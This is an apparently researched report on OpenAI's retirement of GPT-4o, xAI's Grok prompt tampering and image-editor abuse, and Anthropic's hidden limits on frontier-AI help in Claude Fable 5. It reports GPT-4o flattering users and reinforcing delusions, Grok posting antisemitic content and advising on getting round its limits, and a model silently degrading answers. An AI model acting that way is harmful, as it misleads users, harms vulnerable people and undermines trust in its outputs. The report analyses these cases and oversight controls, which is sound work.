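Like any filter, routing makes mistakes. It may switch a person describing an ordinary bad day to an unfamiliar model, or fail to switch a person in danger. OpenAI did not publish how many messages it rerouted or how often the rerouting was warranted, so outsiders can't judge whether the protection was worth the annoyance.

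### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several older models. It said it had restored GPT-4o in August because some paying users needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth. Since then, it had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used. It did not give safety as a reason.

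OpenAI did not specify which users it had counted in its figure of 0.1 percent. If it included people on the free plan, most of those counted could not have chosen GPT-4o. If, for example, one user in twenty pays, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with a choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that about 100,000 people a day chose GPT-4o, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the number choosing GPT-4o may well have been higher.

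Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. They had it for seven weeks longer than individual subscribers, who included most of the people likely to have treated the model as a companion.

GPT-4o also remained in the API, and some users began building their own replacements with it, but they could only reach an older model there. Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API's copy of the version used in ChatGPT. In August 2026 the newest fixed snapshot still available dated from November 2024, so outside researchers can't test the GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT in 2025.

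### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the protests through 1,482 English posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27 percent of posts expressed relational attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a friend or a source of comfort, and 13 percent described dependence on it for work. Both themes appeared in 6 percent of posts.

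Those shares look modest partly because 59 percent of the posts matched none of the ten themes. Among the 611 that matched at least one, two-thirds expressed attachment. Some people had named their chatbot and believed that it existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai argues that these people could do little except protest, because they did not think they could take their companion to another service.

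Lai also tested whether losing the choice led to a particular kind of anger, using a program that searched each post for keywords. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording about lost choice, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also mentioned rights, consent or having a say, compared with about 15 percent of the others. People who used stronger wording were not clearly more or less likely to write about grief or betrayal. Because the group is so small, the result only hints that some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model and might have been avoided with a different procedure.

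Wu's collection, published in August 2026, is far larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them using written definitions. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to sort, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count toward up to two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
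|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11% |

The protesters' demands also went beyond the hashtag. The most common, found in 46 percent of posts containing any demand, was for OpenAI to explain and answer for what it did to its models. Keeping or restoring GPT-4o came second, at 42 percent. Demands for fair transitions, including reasonable notice, appeared in about 12 percent, and demands for compensation or another remedy in only 1 percent.

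Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons in only 200 posts, by comparing how five AI models and one human reader sorted them. They agreed moderately to substantially on the main categories. Wu has not yet checked demands or general themes this way, so the smaller percentages for demands could change.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, almost all from X. Naito found emotional attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78 percent) and 29 of 76 English ones (38 percent). The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito and GPT-5 classified the posts separately, and their classifications matched for 82 percent. He attributes the gap to people in Japan having a stronger sense of themselves as part of their relationships. That may be right, but the study can't separate culture from other differences,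 such as who uses X in each language and what they use ChatGPT for.

None of these percentages describes GPT-4o's users as a whole. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270 people who wrote about ten posts each. Even by the low estimate of 100,000 daily users, Wu's 6,270 posters would equal only about 6 percent of them. People who post under a hashtag to save a model are presumably fonder of it than most users. Someone relieved to be rid of GPT-4o had little reason to post, and someone it had talked into a delusion might have posted in its defence. The studies are good evidence of what the campaigners wanted and how they explained it, but they don't establish how many users were attached, how badly the loss hurt them or whether GPT-4o had been good for them.

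### Replika in 2023

OpenAI could have expected some of this. Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and many users treat theirs as a romantic partner. In 2023 its maker removed erotic roleplay. In a case study that Lai summarises, Ciriello and colleagues (2024) found that users took the abrupt change as the death of their companion and accused the company of betrayal. Users' freedom to conduct the relationship as they wished conflicted with the provider's control over its own product, much as it did in the dispute over GPT-4o two years later.

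Other research on Replika helps explain the strong reaction. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School study in which about 37 percent of Replika users described their companion as a partner. On average, users were more satisfied with their relationship with the companion than with any human relationship except those with close family. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 people whose attachment to a chatbot mostly grew gradually as they talked to it. If that is typical, a company that changes a companion in its first weeks will hurt fewer people than one that waits a year.

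The comparison with Replika is imperfect. Replika sold companionship, and its users had signed up for it. Most people came to ChatGPT for other things, and OpenAI did not advertise GPT-4o as a friend. The Replika change also removed one kind of conversation but left the app running, so it was more like OpenAI's routing than the retirement of a whole model.

### Whether the newer models were colder, or safer

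Protesters often complained that GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this with 14 scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each, on topics such as panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and growing dependence on the chatbot. The researchers sent the same messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini five times each, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

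| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5-mini recognised crises clearly better than GPT-4o but was clearly worse at staying within the limits of what a chatbot should advise.

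Averaging scores over a whole conversation hides the worst moments. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and in two of the five runs it missed the crisis altogether at that stage. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. But GPT-4o did better at avoiding unsafe advice with the person who had panic attacks, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64. GPT-4o tended to send people to a doctor, while GPT-5-mini was more likely to advise them itself.

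This is the best available test of the protesters' complaint, but it is small. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and nobody had compared its scores with human clinicians' scores. The test ran the models through the API with a short neutral system prompt, without the memory and personality settings that shaped GPT-4o in ChatGPT. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, and few of the people who missed GPT-4o would have been comparing it with GPT-5-mini. All three empathy scores were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear.

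Users may also have meant something different by empathy than the judge did, which gave high marks for recognising and reflecting a person's feelings. Keeman and Keeman cite earlier work in which people rated GPT-4's replies as about 31 percent more empathetic than human ones, although GPT-4's relied on flattery, emojis and stock reassurance. If GPT-4o's warmth came partly from similar habits, its users could notice the loss without the score changing. The Keemans prefer another explanation, that GPT-4o was more erratic and people remembered its best moments. Its empathy scores varied a little more than GPT-5-mini's, but less than those of o4-mini, which had no comparable following.

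### Dependence as a reason to keep GPT-4o, or to remove it

Platformer argued in August 2025 that AI companies should give people at least several months to leave a model, unless the model risks catastrophic harm. Lai recommends planned endings for companion-like models, such as archives, optional access to the old version, or ways to carry part of the relationship over to a new one. Naito suggests gradual rollouts and a short period in which both models are available. All three assume that the company let users become dependent, so it owes them some care when it ends the service. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expected some users to grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing a support system.

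Others think users' attachment to GPT-4o is itself the harm. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". On this view, people will defend a model that flatters them, so the company should not treat their loyalty as evidence that the model is good for them. Naito favours gentle transitions but warns that attachment can make later safety changes too difficult for a company to carry out.

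This side also points to lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide on 11 April that year, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more suits followed in California that November, four of them over suicides. A complaint presents one side's selection of the evidence, and a court has to decide whether the conversations caused the death. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI launched the update it soon withdrew, so his case concerns a version of GPT-4o that the company had no plans to roll back.

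Transcripts give some independent support. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The analysis found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. That is a tiny share, but people choose which conversations to post, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Many protesters wrote that GPT-4o had relieved their depression or anxiety, and some were surely right, but these reports are weaker evidence than they seem. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more even as it distorted their judgment. It is hard to tell from a person's own report whether a model helped them or was just pleasant to talk to. The Keemans' results add a more specific worry, since when GPT-4o missed the signs of a crisis, a user in that state would be poorly placed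 to notice.

Yet none of this justifies removing the model overnight. If people were unhealthily dependent on GPT-4o, its abrupt removal was likely to hurt them most. Someone can consistently hold that OpenAI should have retired GPT-4o, but gradually. People still disagree about how much harm the model would have done in the meantime, and nobody has measured it. Doing so would require following a random sample of GPT-4o's users, including those who said nothing publicly, before and after the change. OpenAI could have done this in August 2025 or February 2026.

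There is also no good evidence that advance notice makes a removal easier for users to accept. Posting under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, which came with two weeks' warning, rather than around the August removal, which came with none. But the February removal was final, and the campaign had had six months to organise by then. The warning also gave people something to campaign against.

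### How much notice OpenAI gave in 2026

OpenAI decides for itself how long to keep a model available after announcing its retirement, subject to any duties under consumer law. The notice given to ChatGPT users has varied widely.

| Model | Announcement | Departure from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
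| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Reported 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | About four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Reported 24 November 2026 | Due 23 December 2026 | About four weeks |

The retirement date for GPT-5.5 comes from *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The date for GPT-5.6 comes from *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026), which adds that GPT-6.2 Sol becomes the default. Users again objected. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 consider its replacement inferior.

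OpenAI gives organisations more help when it retires a model. Enterprise and education customers can switch on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. In the API, OpenAI labels a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, emails affected customers and keeps the model running until the shutdown date.

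GPT-4o was retired with fifteen days' notice, the shortest of any 2026 retirement whose notice is known, although Altman had promised plenty and no other model had so devoted a following. Fifteen days might still be right for a harmful model, and we can extend the rule in the first section to show when. Suppose that an old model does 5 units more harm than good each day it stays, and that removing it without warning causes 200 units of disruption. The model would do 70 units of net harm during two weeks' notice, so the notice is worth giving if it prevents more than 35 percent of the disruption. Over ninety days the model would do 450 units of net harm, more than all the disruption the notice is meant to reduce.

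If routing people in distress to a safer model cuts the net harm to 1 unit a day, 90 days' notice would cause only 90 units of harm, and would be worthwhile if it prevented at least 45 percent of the disruption. OpenAI had such a system in place from September 2025, so it could then have given longer notice at less risk than in August.

In January 2026, OpenAI described GPT-4o as a model that few people still used and that took attention away from newer ones. That roughly matches the case of a model that does no net harm, where giving notice before retirement does not hurt users and the company pays only to keep the model running. On that account, OpenAI could have given GPT-4o the 90 days that o3 got. Only a judgement that GPT-4o was dangerous would have supported retiring it sooner, and OpenAI did not make one publicly.

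## Grok's changed instructions in 2025 and its image editing in 2026

Two faults at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2025 came from a few lines of instructions, whereas OpenAI's reversals involved whole models. xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that people can use privately in an app or on a website, or publicly by tagging it in a post on X, Musk's social network. A bad instruction on X affects replies that everyone can see, which does more harm but also makes the fault easier to spot. The third episode, in the winter of 2025–26, involved Grok's image editor. xAI and X restricted it in stages while governments in Asia, Europe and North America pressed them to go further.

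### An edit at 3:15 in the morning

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and xAI fixed the fault after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt of Grok's account on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, which the company called a violation of its "internal policies and core values", as IT-Online reports. xAI restored the previous prompt and published its explanation on 16 May, according to The Decoder. It said that the person had got round its existing review of prompt changes, but Neowin notes that it did not say who the person was.

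This was the second such case in three months. In February, an employee had changed the prompt without approval, and Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee. Both times xAI blamed an individual's misconduct, but the company had also made it possible for one person to change the prompt.

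After the May incident, xAI made three promises, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch at all hours for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

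### Why a prompt needs its own review

The company's servers send the system prompt to the model with every message. An engineer who saves a new version of the prompt can change the next reply to every user, and can undo the change just as quickly by restoring the old version. A new model snapshot has to go through training, testing and usually a gradual rollout, which takes weeks but gives many colleagues a chance to object.

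A prompt edit skips those chances unless the company puts some of them back. The most obvious is a second approval, where the system blocks a new prompt until someone other than its author approves it. The software has to enforce this, because someone at xAI got around a rule in May that people were merely expected to follow. A second approval could delay an urgent repair, so it makes sense to let any engineer on duty restore the last approved prompt without one, while still requiring it for new prompts. If the engineer restores the old prompt by mistake, users get a version that colleagues had already accepted.

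A change log records who edited what, when and why, so the engineer on duty during an incident can use it to find the edit to undo. xAI evidently kept some record of this kind, because it could date the May edit to within minutes, but the record did not prevent the incident.

The company also has time to run a short test before releasing an edit. If the edit spoils one reply in 20, a test of the new prompt on 50 recent posts has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of producing at least one spoiled reply. If it spoils only one reply in 200, the same chance requires about 500 posts, which a large service can still run in minutes. The May fault appeared in so many unrelated conversations that a small test would probably have caught it.

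Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for bad instructions, but usually only after they take effect. Round-the-clock monitoring handles problems the other checks miss. The people on duty need to be able to restore the old prompt themselves, even overnight, because a team that can only report a problem has to wait for someone else to act.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

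xAI blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, it had updated some of the code that supplies Grok's account on X, and the update brought back a set of discarded instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The Decoder's later report explains that the instructions also led Grok to take its tone from other people's posts on X, extremist ones included.

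The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. in California on Tuesday 8 July, early evening on the East Coast. That fits reports that Grok's account stopped replying that evening, though people could still use Grok privately. xAI first announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. That sounds like a filter on Grok's replies. xAI published a full explanation and an apology that weekend.

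xAI's explanation is incomplete. xAI counted its 16 hours from Monday night, but the line about political incorrectness had been in the prompt since the weekend, and "deprecated" is an odd word for a line only days old. The Decoder lists that line among the instructions xAI removed. Both changes probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much each did.

xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and published a new prompt, whereas in May it had simply restored an earlier version. The Decoder reports that in the new prompt xAI told Grok not to merely echo consensus views, to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that the media and posts on X are biased. xAI therefore deliberately kept some of the attitude that had caused trouble.

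xAI also said that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in the apology quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk was less sure. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reports. Both statements can be true if the instructions set off the behaviour and the model's training, which included posts from X, supplied the material. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought a real repair would probably require retraining, and called prompt edits and filters "Band-Aids". A company can thus change a prompt in minutes and still leave the cause of the problem in the weights.

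The July episode came less than two months after xAI's promises, so it is a fair test of them.

| Promise of May 2025 | In place by July? | Would it have stopped the July posts? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the system prompts | Yes | No. The new line was public before the posts appeared, and the old instructions came in through separate code |
| Prevent edits without a review | Unclear, since xAI did not describe the new checks | Only if the reviewers had also examined that code and objected to the new line |
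| Monitor at all hours | Unclear | It should have shortened the 16 hours, but could not have prevented the first posts |

In its apology, xAI thanked X users for helping to identify the problem, which suggests that its own monitoring was not enough. That month, members of Congress asked xAI about the promised checks in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). They also asked what testing xAI does before it updates Grok, and whether it had followed a different process on 14 May, when the same unauthorised change supposedly led Grok to deny the Holocaust. On 19 September, the European Commission sent X questions about the antisemitic posts, according to PPC Land.

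A better control for the July fault would cover the whole text that reaches the model. The servers assemble that text from several pieces, including the standing instructions, the posts in the thread and anything other programs add. A reviewer can approve the main file without knowing that another program will insert old instructions. Software can compare the standing part of the assembled text with the approved version and raise an alarm whenever they differ. Tests would also have to include hostile threads, because an old instruction to match a post's tone does little damage when the post is harmless.

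None of this helps much if the people in charge want the change. xAI called the February and May edits unauthorised, but it did not describe the July line that way and had published that line under its own name. Requiring a second approval protects a company from a rogue employee but offers little protection from a decision by the owner, unless a reviewer can refuse him.

### The image editor, December 2025 to January 2026

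In late 2025, X built Grok's image editor into the social network. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how a user could take a photograph somebody else had posted, ask Grok to alter it, and publish the result on X. Many people asked Grok to undress women.

The Paris non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of these were people presenting as women. About 2 percent appeared to be minors, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised images over a period of days, including 23,000 that showed children.

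This time the companies had deliberately released a feature with weak limits, rather than someone slipping an instruction past a reviewer. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. heise online's *Media report*, which covers the same investigation, states that xAI's own safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while some competitors had several dozen.

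The companies said nothing at first. An apology circulated for an image of two young girls that Grok had made on 28 December, but it was text Grok had generated at a user's request, not a statement by xAI, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). On 3 January, X's safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who upload it. The account announced no change to the tool, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

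The first restriction came on Friday 9 January, when Grok's account began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images (Nolan, 2026). Anyone could still edit images for free in Grok's separate app and on its website (PiunikaWeb, 2026). xAI introduced the paywall to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool, and users who have given their card details are easier to trace. But the paywall did not limit what subscribers could ask for, so they could still request edits that undressed women in photographs.

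A stricter limit followed on Wednesday 14 January. That afternoon in Europe, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* that Grok had stopped undressing real people in images for users in the EU and the UK, whether or not they paid. X then announced that it had blocked its Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" for all users worldwide. It also stopped users from generating such images of real people from scratch, but only where they are illegal. The announcement covered Grok on X and did not mention the separate app or website.

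On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the restriction was not yet working, and TechSpot cited reports that it was easy to bypass. X had not said what its "technological measures" were, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had changed the model, added a classifier or just blocked certain words. On the day of X's announcement, Musk wrote that Grok should still allow some nudity of imaginary adults, with different limits in different countries.

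xAI imposed the wider block 17 days after the image of the two girls, whereas it had removed the faulty instructions of July 2025 in 16 hours. Switching off an image editor is no harder than changing a prompt, and xAI could have suspended all editing of photographs while it built a proper filter.

### What governments demanded and what they obtained

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day. Indonesia's communication minister, Meutya Hafid, said the block would protect "women, children and the larger community" (Fortune, 2026). The Philippines announced its ban on 15 January, after X's wider restriction. According to the Lowy Institute, all three governments wanted xAI and X to show, before Grok could return, that they complied with local law and had built stronger safeguards. Malaysia had already warned the companies, whose safeguards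 there relied largely on users reporting images after the fact.

Malaysia and the Philippines restored access by the weekend of 24 January, after X agreed to add safety measures. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) includes Indonesia, but Indonesia's ministry did not announce its decision until 1 February. Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that the ministry let Grok resume on "a conditional basis and under strict supervision" after X committed to improving its compliance with Indonesian law. For about three weeks, the block had also cut off Indonesians who used Grok for harmless purposes.

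India threatened instead to take away X's legal protection from liability for what its users post. PTC News (2026) reports that X admitted lapses, removed nearly 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. This took down some of the images but did nothing to stop Grok from making more.

Britain and the European Union left Grok running and opened investigations. The British regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January, the day the paywall appeared, to explain how it was protecting users. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, asking among other things whether X had updated its risk assessment before significantly changing its service. Ofcom (2026) called the restriction of 14 January "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that it narrowed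 the case to illegal content in October and had not yet issued even a provisional finding. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law also prevented Ofcom from investigating the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. Ofcom therefore had little power over the app and website that X had left out of its announcement.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok and sent the Commission a report before adding it, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, while the US government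 largely did not intervene, according to Branch's *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (2026).

California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, hours before X's statement. A coalition of American attorneys general then wrote to xAI. They acknowledged that its measures seemed to have reduced the number of images but asked for assurances that the measures were effective and would last, according to the Maryland Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* reports that they also wanted the safeguards to do more than put the images behind a paywall, and wanted X's users to be able to stop Grok from editing their pictures. Only the last of these demands would give a say to the people in the photographs, who may never have used Grok.

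The blocks in Southeast Asia got commitments from X within weeks, but governments lifted the blocks because of those commitments. The two European investigations could establish much more about what X did before release, but neither had reached a decision nearly a year later.

### Whether the restrictions held

In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit AI-generated images on Grok's platform. Reuters had also found that Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). These findings don't contradict the attorneys general, since a filter that misses some requests can still stop most of them. But X and xAI have not published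 how many requests they block or miss, so nobody outside the companies knows how often the filter fails.

On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued companies including SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI and has renamed xAI as SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the states allege that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users, misled the public about those that remained, and still run a tool that can make non-consensual sexual images and even gives users advice on getting around its limits. No court has ruled on these claims. X's safety team replied the same day that users had deliberately evaded its safeguards and that it had since tightened them. In July, xAI had sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon's *xAI sues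 Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

The controls xAI promised in May 2025 would hardly have helped with the image editor. Publishing a prompt doesn't show which images an editor will produce, and a rule against unreviewed prompt changes doesn't apply to a feature that management chose to launch. Monitoring could have detected the images within hours, but anyone looking at X could have seen them too, and staff had warned xAI beforehand. The safety teams lacked the authority to block the feature or switch it off.

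An outside check before release might have made up for some of that. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual reports X had produced mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item".

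## Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made it less useful for building the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Users couldn't see when the safeguard was active. Anthropic had disclosed it, but on page 13 of a 319-page document. The safeguard caused trouble for the company, which promised on 10 June to make it visible. Anthropic rewrote the document on 11 June but kept the safeguard.

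### How the limit worked

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but it has more safeguards. Its classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the app tells the user.

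Another safeguard covered the development of frontier large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Claude Fable 5, gives examples of the work this safeguard targets: pretraining pipelines (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design.

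Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes much of Anthropic's original description, which the company has since replaced. According to that description, Fable would answer the request itself and "not fall back to a different model", but its abilities would be reduced by "methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a company can switch on for only some requests. Anthropic did not say which of these it used.

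Some press accounts described the limits incorrectly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that Anthropic's documentation didn't mention it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also described a switch to a less capable model. The card's original text contradicts both accounts. In the revised card, Anthropic still describes the first version of the limits as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and adds that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with apparent distress. It found no such increase in distress with the version it launched.

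Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect was negligible for most customers, but it may not have been for those few. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and these sent 0.1 percent of the traffic, Anthropic would have weakened the answers to 30 percent of their requests. If they sent 1 percent of the traffic, the share would have been 3 percent. Many critics insisted that the true figure was higher than 0.03 percent, and nobody outside the company could check.

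### Why Anthropic restricted this work

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would help other developers more quickly build systems as risky as its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban mostly restrained customers who intended to follow it. A spokesperson later also gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a national security reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

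Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its lead. Goldman (2026) points out in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that a laboratory that wants to slow AI down should bar itself from using the top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, which is the reverse of what Anthropic did.

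Howard's proposal would deal with the pace of progress at the frontier but not with Anthropic's other worry, that less careful developers would catch up. The limit didn't suit that worry well either. It depended on the topic of a request, not on how careful the requester was, so a university group with good safeguards would get the same weakened help as a reckless start-up.

The newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the restriction but condemns the secrecy. It argues that a company may reasonably refuse to let rivals use its best product to build competing models, whether for safety reasons, commercial reasons or both. Customers also lost nothing they had before, since Opus 4.8 remained available on its old terms.

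### The reversal

The protests began within hours of the release. According to Goldman, they came from researchers who build open models and dislike Anthropic's closed ones, and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would now turn "a bit dumb" when asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's disease. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says its author had not seen any Anthropic employee publicly defend the policy in the first 24 hours.

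Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* dates the reversal to late evening on Wednesday 10 June. Anthropic apologised and told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It had decided on its own both to introduce the hidden limit and to abandon it, and it named no individual as responsible for either decision.

Protest against a written policy seems to have been the only cause of the reversal. Nobody had reported a measured harm, such as a failed experiment traced to a weakened answer, and Anthropic did not cite one. A day was hardly long enough to find such a case, and because the limits were hidden, finding one would have been difficult even in a year. A rising count of complaints about particular answers, the usual kind of trigger, therefore could not have worked here.

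| | First version, 9 June | Revised version, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Frontier LLM development | The same |
| Flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Fable 5 answers with reduced ability | Opus 4.8 answers |
| What the app user sees | Nothing | A notice naming the model that answered |
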